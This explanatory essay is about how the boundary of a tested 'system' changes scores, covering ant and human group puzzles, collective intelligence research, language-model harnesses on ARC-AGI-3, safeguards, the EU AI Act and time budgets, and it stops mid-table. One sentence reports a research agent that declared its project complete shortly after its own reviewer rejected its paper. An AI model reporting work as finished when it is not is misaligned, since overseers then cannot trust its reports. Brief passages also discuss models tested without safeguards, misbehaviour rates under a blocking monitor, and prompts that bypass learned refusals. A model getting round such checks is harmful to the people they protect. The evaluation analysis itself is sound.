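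The abstract says that ants perform better in larger groups and that "the opposite is true for humans". The claim about humans is too broad, because it holds only for groups that couldn't talk. Groups that could talk beat single people when the examiner counts attempts, but they would rank behind single people if the examiner counted seconds, because their long discussions made them considerably slower than all the other solvers.

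People did better than ants on average, and Ofer Feinerman, who leads the laboratory, told the Taipei Times (2025) that individual humans always beat individual ants. The gap narrowed but did not reverse when both species worked in groups without speech. The two ranges of results then overlapped slightly, with the best ant groups doing better than the slowest human groups, according to the Weizmann Institute. This is a much weaker result than the one in The Times of Israel's headline, *In real-life version of the 'piano movers puzzle,' ants won*. The best of one group can beat the worst of another even when their typical members differ greatly, just as some ten-year-olds can outrun some adults.

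Groups of ants rank above single ants, but groups of people who can't talk to each other rank below single people. To check a claim such as "groups are smarter than individuals", we therefore need to know the species and how its members can communicate.

Even within a species, the comparison between individuals and groups is imperfect, because enlarging the puzzle keeps its geometry the same but changes what each member can see. A person moving a small T alone can see the whole maze, whereas someone holding one of many handles on a large T may not see around the corner. Some of the silent groups' poor performance may therefore come from their members' view of the maze rather than their number.

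### How the ants remember a direction

Dreyer and colleagues explain the ants' improvement with a simple model. An ant that has just taken hold of the load pulls towards the nest. After about ten seconds it stops leading and follows, pulling in the direction the load is moving at the point where the ant holds it. The tendency to follow is stronger in larger groups.

This rule has different effects at different group sizes. In experiments with a load on a hinge, *Maximal response to a mechanical leader at critical group size* (2025) found that two to four ants moved it erratically. In a large group, most ants are following the load at any moment, so one newcomer can't easily turn it. The load keeps going in the same direction and slides along any wall it hits until it reaches an opening. Small groups move more like a random walker and waste effort in dead ends.

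Dreyer and colleagues describe this persistence as short-term memory. The group keeps heading in the direction it was already going, although no single ant needs to remember that direction. The researchers compare this to solving a maze by keeping one hand on the wall. The ants occasionally leave the wall and hit it again somewhere else, so they avoid the endless loops that can trap a strict wall-follower. Czaczkes (2025) calls the discovery of this collective memory extremely exciting in a commentary, *Memory encoded in the interactions of ants*.

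The group of ants can fairly be said to have a memory if memory means a stored state that affects later behaviour. The state is the alignment of the ants' pulls, which lasts longer than any one ant leads. But it stores very little, and the group doesn't record which openings it has tried. Persistence alone can also help a single amoeba to search.

This memory also makes the system boundary harder to draw. The ants sense one another's pulls through the load, so the load is also their means of communication. Without it they would have no alignment and no memory of this kind, yet an examiner would normally assign it to the environment because it is part of the puzzle.

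Biologists usually explain the advantage of groups by saying that they pool independent information, as *Collective route memories emerge through differential forgetting of navigational information* notes. Condorcet's jury theorem is the best-known version of this explanation. If nine people each have a 60% chance of choosing the right option, independently of one another, a majority will be right about 73% of the time. But if each has a 40% chance, the majority will be right only about 27% of the time.

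The second calculation helps to explain the results for the silent groups of people. Dreyer and colleagues found that the people who pulled first in effect took a majority vote, because their combined force set the load's direction and everyone else quickly joined in. In this puzzle the obvious move is usually wrong, so a vote can make matters worse. The votes were probably not independent either. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that people who can't debate give up their own opinion and choose what they expect the others to choose. Groups that could talk had a chance to argue for a less obvious move before anyone pulled.

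### Do larger ant groups always do better?

A 2026 follow-up study in the *Journal of the Royal Society Interface* tested the ants on five puzzles. iDNES.cz's *Mravenci potvrdili rčení víc hlav víc ví* describes loads shaped like the letters I, T and H, which the ants had to move through one gap, and versions of the T and H puzzles with two gaps. Groups of nearly every size did about equally well on the easiest puzzle. On the T, medium-sized groups began to outperform small ones, and on the H only the largest groups had a substantial advantage.

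The experimenters kept the weight of the load per ant constant, according to Infobae's *Un estudio con laberintos y hormigas* (2026), because a large group might otherwise win through strength alone. The study also had something like a chance baseline. In simulations, the easy puzzles needed no intelligence, since tilting and shaking the maze would eventually make the load fall out. A test using only such puzzles would have found no benefit from group size, and would have revealed little about problem-solving in any case.

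The simple simulations failed on the harder puzzles. The researchers then added antlike features, such as pulling at different points and aiming for the next opening, but Infobae reports that the simulated ants matched the real ones only when the researchers adjusted the settings for each maze. The real ants seemed to use the same rules in every maze. Their method may therefore not be fully understood, even though the leader-and-follower model closely reproduced their behaviour on the original T.

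### Three ways to score a team

The scores so far are for the group as a whole. An examiner could also divide the group's score by the number of members, or measure how much the group adds to what its best member can do alone. The table below shows three invented teams that each worked on the same 50 puzzles.

| Invented team | Members | Puzzles the team solved | Solved per member | Best member alone | Gain over best member |
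|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 8 | 48 | 6 | 45 | +3 |
| Birch | 3 | 30 | 10 | 32 | −2 |
| Cedar | 5 | 35 | 7 | 15 | +20 |

Ash solves the most puzzles, Birch solves the most per member, and Cedar gains the most from working together. A customer who needs the puzzles solved would do best to hire Ash. An employer who pays for each member may prefer Birch, although Birch's best member would do better without the other two. A researcher who wants to know whether cooperation helps would learn most from Cedar.

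On the per-member score, a group of seven real ants that succeeds half the time gets 0.07 solutions per ant, nearly six times the 0.0125 for a group of 80 that always succeeds. But this comparison assumes that the work could be shared out differently, and seven ants can't carry a load built for 80. It's also unclear what number to divide by. *Ant groups optimally amplify the effect of transiently informed individuals* lists taking turns at the load among the behaviours this species relies on, so more ants may contribute to a solution than are holding the load at any one time.

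The gain over the best member has a different problem, because a group contains more individuals who might succeed by luck. *Problem-solving in groups of common marmosets (Callithrix jacchus)* controlled for this by comparing real groups of these small monkeys with "virtual groups", which pooled the scores of animals tested alone. The real groups were more likely to solve the problems and solved them faster, so their advantage could not come only from having more animals.

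This baseline considerably affects the comparison for ants. If a single ant had a 10% chance of solving the puzzle, the chance that at least one of seven ants succeeded separately would be 52%, about the same as the success rate of the real groups of seven. If the single ant's chance were 2%, that figure would be only 13%, and the real groups would have a clear advantage. Success rates alone therefore don't show how much the small groups gained from cooperation. For the large groups, the load's movement is stronger evidence of cooperation than the success rate, because many separate random searches would not produce one smooth path along a wall.

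Against the same baseline, even the human groups that could talk did poorly. If one person has a 60% chance of solving the puzzle in under 13 attempts, there is an 84% chance that at least one of two people working separately will. The talking groups had more members but succeeded only about 75% of the time. They beat the average person but, the Weizmann Institute reports, did not match their best individual. Dreyer and colleagues infer that talking didn't help the groups identify a competent member and follow her lead.

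### Artificial agents scored one by one

An examiner can copy an artificial agent exactly and control what it sees and what it tells other agents. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) uses groups of such agents to study specialisation, in which members choose the problems that suit them. It treats specialisation as a source of group intelligence distinct from adding agents and from improving joint decisions.

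In *Measuring Universal Intelligence in Agent-Based Systems Using the Anytime Intelligence Test* (2015), Nader Chmait, David Dowe and colleagues gave groups a test derived from the Legg-Hutter formula. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed the original test in 2010 to assess any kind of agent, including extraterrestrial life (*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, 2011). "Anytime" means that the examiner can stop the test at any point, and that the estimate of the agent's intelligence improves the longer the test runs (*An architecture for the evaluation of intelligent systems*, 2011).

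In the version for groups, the agents move around a grid that contains two objects, called Good and Evil. Agents earn a positive reward for being near Good and a negative one for being near Evil. Both objects move in patterns, and the examiner makes the task harder by choosing patterns that take a longer program to describe. An agent does well if it can predict where Good will go. Moving at random should earn an average reward of about zero, which gives the test the baseline that the Legg-Hutter formula lacks.

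Chmait and colleagues scored each group by the average reward of its agents. Each agent collects its own reward, so this average does not divide one shared success among the members, as it does with the ants. The score shows whether an agent does better in a group than alone, but it can fall even when the group's total reward rises. If two agents earn 0.5 and 0.3 per turn, adding a third that earns 0.1 raises the total from 0.8 to 0.9 but lowers the average from 0.4 to 0.3.

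They found that cooperation significantly raised intelligence per agent in some settings but not in others, depending on how the agents chose moves and how complex the task was. In a companion paper, *Observation, Communication and Intelligence in Agent-Based Systems* (2015), Chmait and colleagues varied how much the agents could see and how much they could tell one another. Communication helped most when each agent could see little, which makes sense because an agent that can already see Good has little to learn from its neighbour. They also identified circumstances in which this pattern did not hold.

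These results apply to simple programs in one kind of grid world. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) concludes that a test covering every possible agent in a reasonable time is only a theoretical idea, though narrower tests may work for particular niches. Evaluators of language model teams also have to choose whether to score the team or its members, but those members can do far more than chase an object around a grid.

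### Does a group have a general intelligence?

The ants solved only one kind of puzzle. Psychologists can test whether a group of people that does well at one kind of task also does well at others. Individuals usually do, which is the pattern behind the general factor in IQ tests. If groups also have a general factor, and their members' scores don't explain it, that is a reason to treat the group as an agent with its own intelligence.

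In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley, Christopher Chabris and colleagues tested 699 people in groups of two to five on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. A single factor, which they called collective intelligence, accounted for more than 40% of the variation between groups. It correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of the most intelligent member (0.19). Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, if they shared speaking turns more equally, and if they included more women.

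Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) reanalysed data from this and related studies in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*. They argued that the general factor explained little of the variation in performance on many of the tasks, and that it could partly be an artefact. For instance, if some groups make little effort on anything, they will score low on every task, which will produce a general factor that reflects effort rather than ability.

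In *Smart Groups of Smart People* (2017), Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta challenged the other half of the claim. In three studies with 312 people, they found that individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and they found no support for the effects of turn-taking or of the number of women. On their account, a group has a general level of ability, but it comes from the members.

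Christoph Riedl and colleagues, including two of the original authors, gave the main reply in *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (2021). They combined data from 22 studies, covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, and again found a general factor, which also predicted performance on tasks outside the test. How the members worked together predicted a group's score on this factor better than their individual skill did.

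The larger sample makes it hard to dismiss the factor as an accident of the 2010 data. It is less certain that the factor is independent of individual ability, because the balance between skill and teamwork probably depends on which groups and tasks the researchers choose. If the tasks are puzzles that one able person can solve for the whole group, individual IQ should matter a great deal. Differences in how members cooperate can affect the results more when the tasks require negotiation or the members are about equally intelligent.

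### From the group to the member and back

The success of 80 ants doesn't show that any of them understands the puzzle, and Dreyer and colleagues say that a single ant can't grasp its overall shape. A related study, *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing*, gives a clearer example. When small beads blocked a corridor, the load took a median of 182 seconds to get through, compared with 13 seconds in an empty corridor. Ants cleared beads from the route before the load arrived, as if planning for it. But each ant was reacting to a nearby scent mark, so only the group, at most, showed foresight.

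We can't safely infer a group's ability from its members' either. Most of the people in the silent groups could presumably have solved the puzzle alone, yet the groups did badly. A group of ants can also fail even when its members know the way home, because a single ant can walk through gaps that are too small for the load. *A locally-blazed ant trail achieves efficient collective navigation despite limited information* points out that an ant's knowledge of the way home may therefore conflict with the route needed for the load. In other cases, individual knowledge helps the group. In CORDIS's *Collective cognition in ants augmented by individual consciousness*, Feinerman says that collective motion gets a load over rocks but would leave it stuck in dead ends without the navigation of individual ants.

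These inferences fail because they leave out how the members affect one another. With that information, it is sometimes possible to work out the group's behaviour from the members', as in the leader-and-follower model of the T puzzle. Inferring the members' behaviour from the group's is harder, because quite different members might produce the same result. For example, an employer could use Bates and Gupta's finding to predict that a team of people with high IQs will do well, but she couldn't use one team's good result to decide which member to promote.

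The most direct way to measure one member's contribution is to change that member and watch the group. In the hinged-load experiments, a robot pushed on the load as a newly arrived ant would. The group responded most strongly at a critical size, between the small groups that moved erratically and the large ones that moved steadily. The effect of the same push therefore depends on the size of the group, so an examiner can't assign the member who makes it a fixed share of the group's score.

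## A language model and the software around it

A language model's performance also depends on the software around it. Engineers can isolate this effect more easily than biologists can with ants, because they can run an identical model in two programs and compare the results. On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for the model on the same set of puzzle games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The two runs used different harnesses. A harness is the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools, memory and control flow.

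### Weights, harness, product and user

Training a language model produces its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what text it generates. The weights are the smallest thing an examiner could call the agent. Adding a harness, the software that runs the model and connects it to tools, makes a system that can keep notes, run programs or play a game. A deployed product such as ChatGPT also includes safeguards that block, monitor or interrupt some of what the model would otherwise do. The largest system an examiner could choose also includes the person using the product.

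Nobody can test a model's weights alone, because some program has to turn the task into text and the model's text into actions. Most tests leave out the user, who can also affect the result. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes how the model can ask the user a question and, while waiting, continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. The finished work then depends partly on the user's reply.

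### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces the puzzle games, which are played on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player has at most seven kinds of action and gets no instructions, so it has to work out the rules and what counts as winning from its own moves.

Each level is scored by dividing the human baseline's number of actions by the player's and squaring the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a program that needs 20 earns 25% and one that needs 100 earns 1%. Later levels count for more, and the final score is an average over all the games. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, no leading model reached 1%.

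Only moves in the game count as actions, not reasoning, calculations or calls to other programs, so the score depends on what the examiner puts inside the system boundary. A system that includes a simulator of the game can try a hundred moves there without adding to its action count, while a system without one may have to try them in the game itself.

### What the harness carries over

A language model doesn't automatically retain earlier requests, so during a game it can use only what it learned in training and what the harness sends it before each move. The harness therefore has to select what to keep as the record of the game grows.

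OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how, in July, the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each move. Private reasoning is the text a model generates before its reply. The model still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

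Each picture of the grid takes at least 4,096 characters, one per cell, so the model's input could include at most the last 42 pictures. One level of a public game takes people about 50 actions. Even if the model played as efficiently as a person, its input would no longer include the start of that level by the end. Under the scoring rule, a model that doubles its number of actions by rediscovering lost information loses three quarters of its credit.

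OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and the other, called compaction, summarised a long record instead of cutting off its beginning. On the 25 public games, the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model also generated about a sixth as much text, apparently because it no longer had to work out the game again before every move.

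ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two such arrangements for the model. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward whatever notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the context-handling features that the model's company designed, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran both on its "semi-private" games, which it keeps off the internet, at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much private reasoning the model generates.

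| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better with the adapter at the lowest setting than with the Standard harness at the highest, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. The best adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run.

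The table contains three ranking reversals between settings of the same model. With the Standard harness, high effort scores 4.5 points below extra high effort and 7.9 below maximum effort, but with the adapter it scores 1.5 and 1.3 points above them. The setting with no reasoning scores 17.7 points above low effort with the Standard harness but 1.3 points below it with the adapter. ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so the small gaps with the adapter may be due to chance.

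The gap of 17.7 points is harder to dismiss. One possible explanation is that a model without private reasoning has to think in the visible reply, which the harness carries over to the next move. At low effort, the model may do the same thinking in private and then lose it. ARC Prize doesn't test this explanation, but if it is right, the Standard harness can lower a model's score for reasoning the way its makers trained it to.

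### Which score belongs to the model?

ARC Prize uses the 62.7% figure to compare models because every company's model is tested under the same conditions. Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games under the official harness, so Astra's improvement over Sol can't come from a better adapter. ARC Prize also believes that a future AI with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

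ARC Prize's original reason for keeping harnesses out of the official scores was that they can contain human knowledge of the games. In an early test, it hired researchers to build general harnesses while looking at only three of the games. On a variant of one other game, a harness from Duke University raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1%. On another, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such results are weak evidence of how a system will do on something new.

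In an extreme case, the harness can contain the whole solution. ARC Prize released one that clears every public game by replaying recorded human moves. The knowledge can also come from another model. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% after learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. That is a real achievement for the pair, but it is little evidence of how well Gemini explores unfamiliar games. Memory and tools are not enough by themselves. An entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* that had memory and could run code scored only 5.2%.

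OpenAI's two settings are different because they contain nothing about the games. OpenAI argues that it trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and that ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, both keep that reasoning. On this view, the official harness tested Sol without something it was trained to use. Testing every model under the same conditions can also handicap some more than others, just as taking away every exam candidate's glasses hurts only those who need them.

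François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every developer. He granted that this could make comparisons between companies less equal, but thought it acceptable if they reported their settings and costs. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

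This policy seems better than the original, which aimed to test models with no harness. According to the official prompt, the model's whole reply would carry over to the next turn, so some software was always managing its memory. Outsiders also can't see everything that happens behind a company's interface, and ARC Prize acknowledged in its March paper that a model might be using tools there.

The line between model and harness also moves over time. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of step-by-step reasoning. Outside researchers first used a harness to prompt an older OpenAI model to reason this way, and OpenAI later built the idea into its o1 model. An examiner who always tests "the model" may therefore be testing more of what used to be in the harness each year.

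TNW's objection that an assembled system scored 99.9%, whereas OpenAI is selling a model, is only partly right. Codex customers get an assembled system, and developers who buy access to the model can turn on the same two settings, so 99.9% is the more relevant of the two scores for them. It is less useful for deciding whether Astra is better than another company's model, unless that model was also tested with its own best settings.

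### What the human players could use

ARC Prize tested members of the public who had never seen the games. They had no instructions, code interpreter or scratch pad. They had one attempt at each game but could restart a level.

ARC Prize ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra built one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize says these results show the combined performance of the model and its tools, and aren't comparable with the human tests.

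By the same reasoning, the Standard harness doesn't quite match the human conditions either. It lets a model write notes, and Astra used them to record exact coordinates, rules and plans in a compact code of its own. The people had nothing to write on, but they could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, while a model in the Standard harness keeps only its notes. The Provider Adapter is closer to the human conditions in this respect, although its record of past reasoning may be much more exact than a person's memory. Neither harness puts the boundary where the human test did, and it's unclear what would, because an examiner can't switch off a person's memory.

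The human score also depends on whether the examiner is scoring a person or a group. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten people tried each game, and a game stayed in the benchmark only if at least two of them finished it. This doesn't show that any one person could finish all the games. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Sol's score of 38.3% is far below 100% but fairly close to that average.

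Human players also set the baseline for scoring programs. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced that this baseline would change from the second-best player on each level to the median player. If the second-best player needed 10 actions and the median player needed 14, a program that needed 20 would score 25% under the old rule and 49% under the new one for the same moves. The median covers only people who completed the level, so it doesn't represent everyone who tried.

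With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels. This is good evidence that Astra with its adapter explores these games at least as efficiently as the people who could finish them, but it doesn't establish the same for Astra in the Standard harness.

### Does the order of the models change?

The gaps between the models' published scores change a lot, but there is no clear change in the models' order. The table below includes Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026.

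| Model | Official harness, semi-private games | Official harness, public games | Other harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | – | 99.9% (Provider Adapter, semi-private games) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – | 99.95% (Strands) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 13.3% | 38.3% (OpenAI's settings, public games) |

In July, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that Opus 5 led the official ranking. A few days later, OpenAI published a score of 38.3% for Sol, which The Decoder reported as a claim that Sol beat Opus 5. But the two models used different harnesses and played different games. Under the official harness, Sol's score on the semi-private games was about 59% of its score on the public ones. If the same proportion held with OpenAI's settings, Sol would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games and stayed behind Opus 5.

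That is a rough guess, and ARC Prize's descriptions of the games don't help refine it. The organization described the public games as easier than the private ones in its paper, but as harder than the semi-private set in its later testing policy. Opus 5 might also improve with settings chosen for it, but The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. We can't tell which model would lead without testing both on the same games, each with its own company's recommended settings.

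Opus 5 can do much better than 30.2% with a better harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 5 completed every level in the company's own harness. This isn't an independent result, and it presumably comes from the public games. Taken at face value, it means the harness added about 70 points, more than twice the gap between Opus 5 and Astra in the official ranking. So a buyer could do better with Opus 5 and a good harness than with Astra and a minimal one. This doesn't reverse the ranking of the two models, because Astra also scores almost 100% with a better harness. When both models are that close to the maximum, the test can't show which of them gains more.

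Finding a reversal requires at least four results, with two models each tested in the same two harnesses on the same tasks. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues designed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard in 2025 for such comparisons, so that the model, the harness and the benchmark can each be varied. Companies' launch tables rarely include enough results to do this. OpenAI's table gives scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert-written questions, only for models with tools. Astra scores 57.2%, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0% and Opus 5 at 63.6%. Scores without tools would help show whether Astra has less knowledge than the others or uses its tools less well.

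Rankings are easiest to reverse when scores are close. On one coding test in the same table, Astra scores 53.3%, Opus 5 53.4% and Claude Fable 5 53.5%. OpenAI ran Astra with a paragraph of instructions, similar to one in Codex, that included avoiding unnecessary test files. A different paragraph might easily change a score by more than 0.2 points, so a test like this can't reliably establish the order of the three models.

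### Safeguards as part of the system

Safeguards usually lower a model's score by design. OpenAI tested Astra without its production safeguards on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, compared with 78.5% for Sol. The public version of Astra refuses to write demonstration attacks, so it would presumably score far lower. OpenAI also plans to offer some defenders a version with looser safeguards through a programme called Daybreak, and the same weights would then have at least three different scores on the same test.

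Safeguards can change how products compare even when the weights are the same. Reports in September 2026 described Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model with different safeguards. They count as one agent if we draw the boundary around the weights, and as two if we include the safeguards. The two products could score very differently on a test of cyberattacks but about the same on a test of history. A customer comparing them for ordinary office work would mainly need to know how often the safeguards interrupt that work.

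When a model refuses to answer, the examiner must also decide what to score. OpenAI gave Fable 5.1 a score of 58.1% on a health benchmark, but used Opus 5 as a fallback when Anthropic's service refused to answer. The score therefore measures two models and a safeguard together. It may be a fair estimate for a customer whose software switches models after a refusal. For a customer without such software, the examiner should score each refusal as an unanswered question.

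Other safeguards improve the score, because the test measures safety. OpenAI measured how often models misbehaved while operating a computer, on tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, so lower percentages below are better. Auto-review, one such safeguard, can block actions the model proposes.

| Model | Without Auto-review | With Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
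| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | – |

Auto-review shrinks the gap between Astra and Sol from 19.6 points to 2.5, but Astra stays ahead. It also moves Sol from behind Fable 5.1 to ahead of it, though Fable 5.1 was tested without any safeguard. This doesn't show that Sol is the safer product, because Fable 5.1's customers may have protections that the test left out. OpenAI compared the companies' models using the scores without safeguards, which was fairer.

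Some safeguards are harder to separate from the weights. Training can make a model refuse a request, while a separate program checks the model's reasoning and stops the task if it detects something suspicious. An examiner can turn off the program, but the learned refusal remains in effect unless someone retrains the model or finds a prompt that bypasses it.

### Matching the boundary to the question

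A researcher comparing models should use the same harness and tasks for each, and preferably repeat the comparison in several harnesses. The Standard scores on ARC-AGI-3 are useful for this, although some models may depend more than others on what the harness leaves out. If the models rank in the same order in every harness, there is good reason to attribute the difference in scores to the models.

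For a customer, the relevant system is the product on sale, with its usual tools and safeguards, but launch scores don't always describe that system. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may give slightly different results from OpenAI's own tests because the prompts and tools differ. TNW reports that, after publishing its launch scores, OpenAI raised Sol's score on a test of software flaws from 5.5% to 11.5%. The new score came from a level of reasoning that customers couldn't buy, and OpenAI said it was looking into restoring the old one. The higher score may be accurate for the weights, but it overstates what a customer could get from the product.

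An examiner judging what a criminal could do with a model has to consider that the safeguards might fail. If the criminal can use only the public product, the examiner should test it with the safeguards on and try to get around them. If the criminal has the weights, because someone stole them or the company published them, safeguards outside the weights no longer matter.

A test without safeguards may still underestimate the danger if it uses a poor harness. An examiner who had run only the Standard harness on ARC-AGI-3 would have missed more than a third of the score Astra could reach. To estimate the worst case, the examiner should use the strongest harness available, even if that makes the comparison between models less equal. The number of attempts the criminal can make also matters, but that is a question of budget.

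### Models and systems in European law

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, also distinguishes a model from the system built around it. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that has significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many systems or applications. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can affect its surroundings. According to the Act's preamble, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

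The distinction between a model and a system matters because different duties apply to each. A company that supplies a general-purpose model has to document it and, if the model is among the most capable, assess and reduce its risks. The duties for a system depend largely on its use, so a program that ranks job applicants falls under stricter rules than one that recommends films, even if both contain the same model. Testing the weights for what they could do in any setting and the product for what it does in one setting follows the same logic.

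The law can't entirely avoid the boundary problem, however. Its strictest duties for models apply to those with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Astra's recorded capability on ARC-AGI-3 could be 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. The Act partly avoids this problem by presuming that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a number that doesn't depend on the harness. But its other criteria for deciding which models qualify include the tools a model has access to, so the assessment still covers part of the surrounding software.

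## Language models given more time, attempts or copies

Even in the same harness, the ranking of two language models can reverse when the examiner gives them more time, money or attempts. The ranking of models against people can reverse too. In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published RE-Bench, a set of seven tasks in machine-learning research, such as making a program run faster on a graphics chip. Human experts and AI agents each started from a working solution, and METR scored them by how much they improved it.

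With 2 hours per task, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as the human experts. With 8 hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agent. The agents produced something useful quickly but then gained little, so the experts, who started slowly and kept improving, overtook them.

But the 32 hours were a total across separate attempts, and only the best attempt counted. Each expert worked for at most 8 hours at a time, so the human result at 32 hours is roughly the best of four attempts, usually by different people. The agents could also divide up their time, and some did best with many 30-minute attempts. So the examiners changed the number of attempts along with the total time, and for the humans they also changed the number of people.

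### Hours, tokens and dollars

Those agents are now two years old. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test that compares AI models with one another at different time limits. It has 26 engineering tasks, including designing an electric aircraft and speeding up a database, with full time limits of 4 to 18 hours. A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100% is an estimate of what current technology allows. Cole and colleagues ran six models at limits from 1/128 of the full time up to all of it.

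OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every time limit up to an eighth of the full time. The two were level at a quarter of the full time, and at the full limit Fable scored 54.6% to Astra's 44.2%. Each doubling of the time added about 5 points to the OpenAI models' scores. For the Anthropic models, a doubling added about 2 points at the shortest limits and about 10 at the longest.

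Cole and colleagues' choice of tasks may have helped Fable 5.2. They rejected any task on which a leading model already did well, and they tested Astra but not Fable 5.2 for this, so Astra may have lost some of its best tasks. However, they also tested Claude Opus 5.5, and it too trailed the OpenAI models at short limits and caught up at the full one. The pattern is probably not just a result of how they chose the tasks.

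A budget can be measured in units other than time, and the leader changes with the unit. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and their makers charge different prices per token.

| What the models have in common | Leader |
|---|---|
| An eighth of the time or less | Astra ahead of Fable 5.2 |
| The full time | Fable 5.2 |
| The same number of tokens, as far as Astra's runs go | Astra |
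| The same cost, from about $0.33 to $50 per attempt | GPT-6.1 Sol |

At the full limit, Fable used 211 million tokens per attempt and Astra used 89 million, but an attempt cost $105 with Fable and $235 with Astra. Fable could therefore be called less or more efficient than Astra, depending on whether efficiency is measured in tokens or dollars. Dollars are probably the better unit for a customer, but a price cut would then raise a model's measured efficiency even if the model stayed the same.

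Extra time helps some agents more than others, and for longer. *ResearchGym* (2026) found that agents' gains on AI research tasks typically levelled off after about nine hours, when the agents were spending much of their effort on retries and on repeating similar experiments. When *AutoDataBench* (2026) gave one agent 180 minutes instead of 45, the agent's score rose from 0.184 to 0.541. Its strongest area also changed, from office automation at the shorter limit to scientific tasks at the longer one, so even a profile of a single model's strengths needs to include the time limit.

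### The deadline as an instruction

A time limit can also change a model's behaviour long before the time runs out. Cole and colleagues told Opus 5.5 that it had either four or eight hours for the aircraft design and kept everything else the same. It scored 14.3 points higher when told it had eight, although 38 of its 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. Opus seems to have planned its work early on to fit the stated limit.

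Other models respond differently to a deadline. Astra uses all the time it is given, while Fable stops after 82% to 88% of it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two research agents that finished with more than half of their money for model use unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the paper again.

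An examiner should report both the budget an agent may use and the budget it does use. If an agent stops early, its low score may reflect poor judgment about when to stop rather than an inability to do better. Whether to count that judgment as part of its capability depends on how the agent will be used. The judgment matters when the agent is left alone overnight, but not when someone can tell it to continue.

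### Success half the time and success four times in five

An examiner can also keep the budget fixed and change how reliable the model has to be. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, makes this easy to do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current method:

1. METR times skilled people on each task, most of which involve software, machine learning or computer security.
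2. It runs the model six times on each task.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time the task takes a person.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon is where it crosses 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. When the model completes these tasks, it usually does so several times faster.

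METR published these figures for two models in late 2025:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
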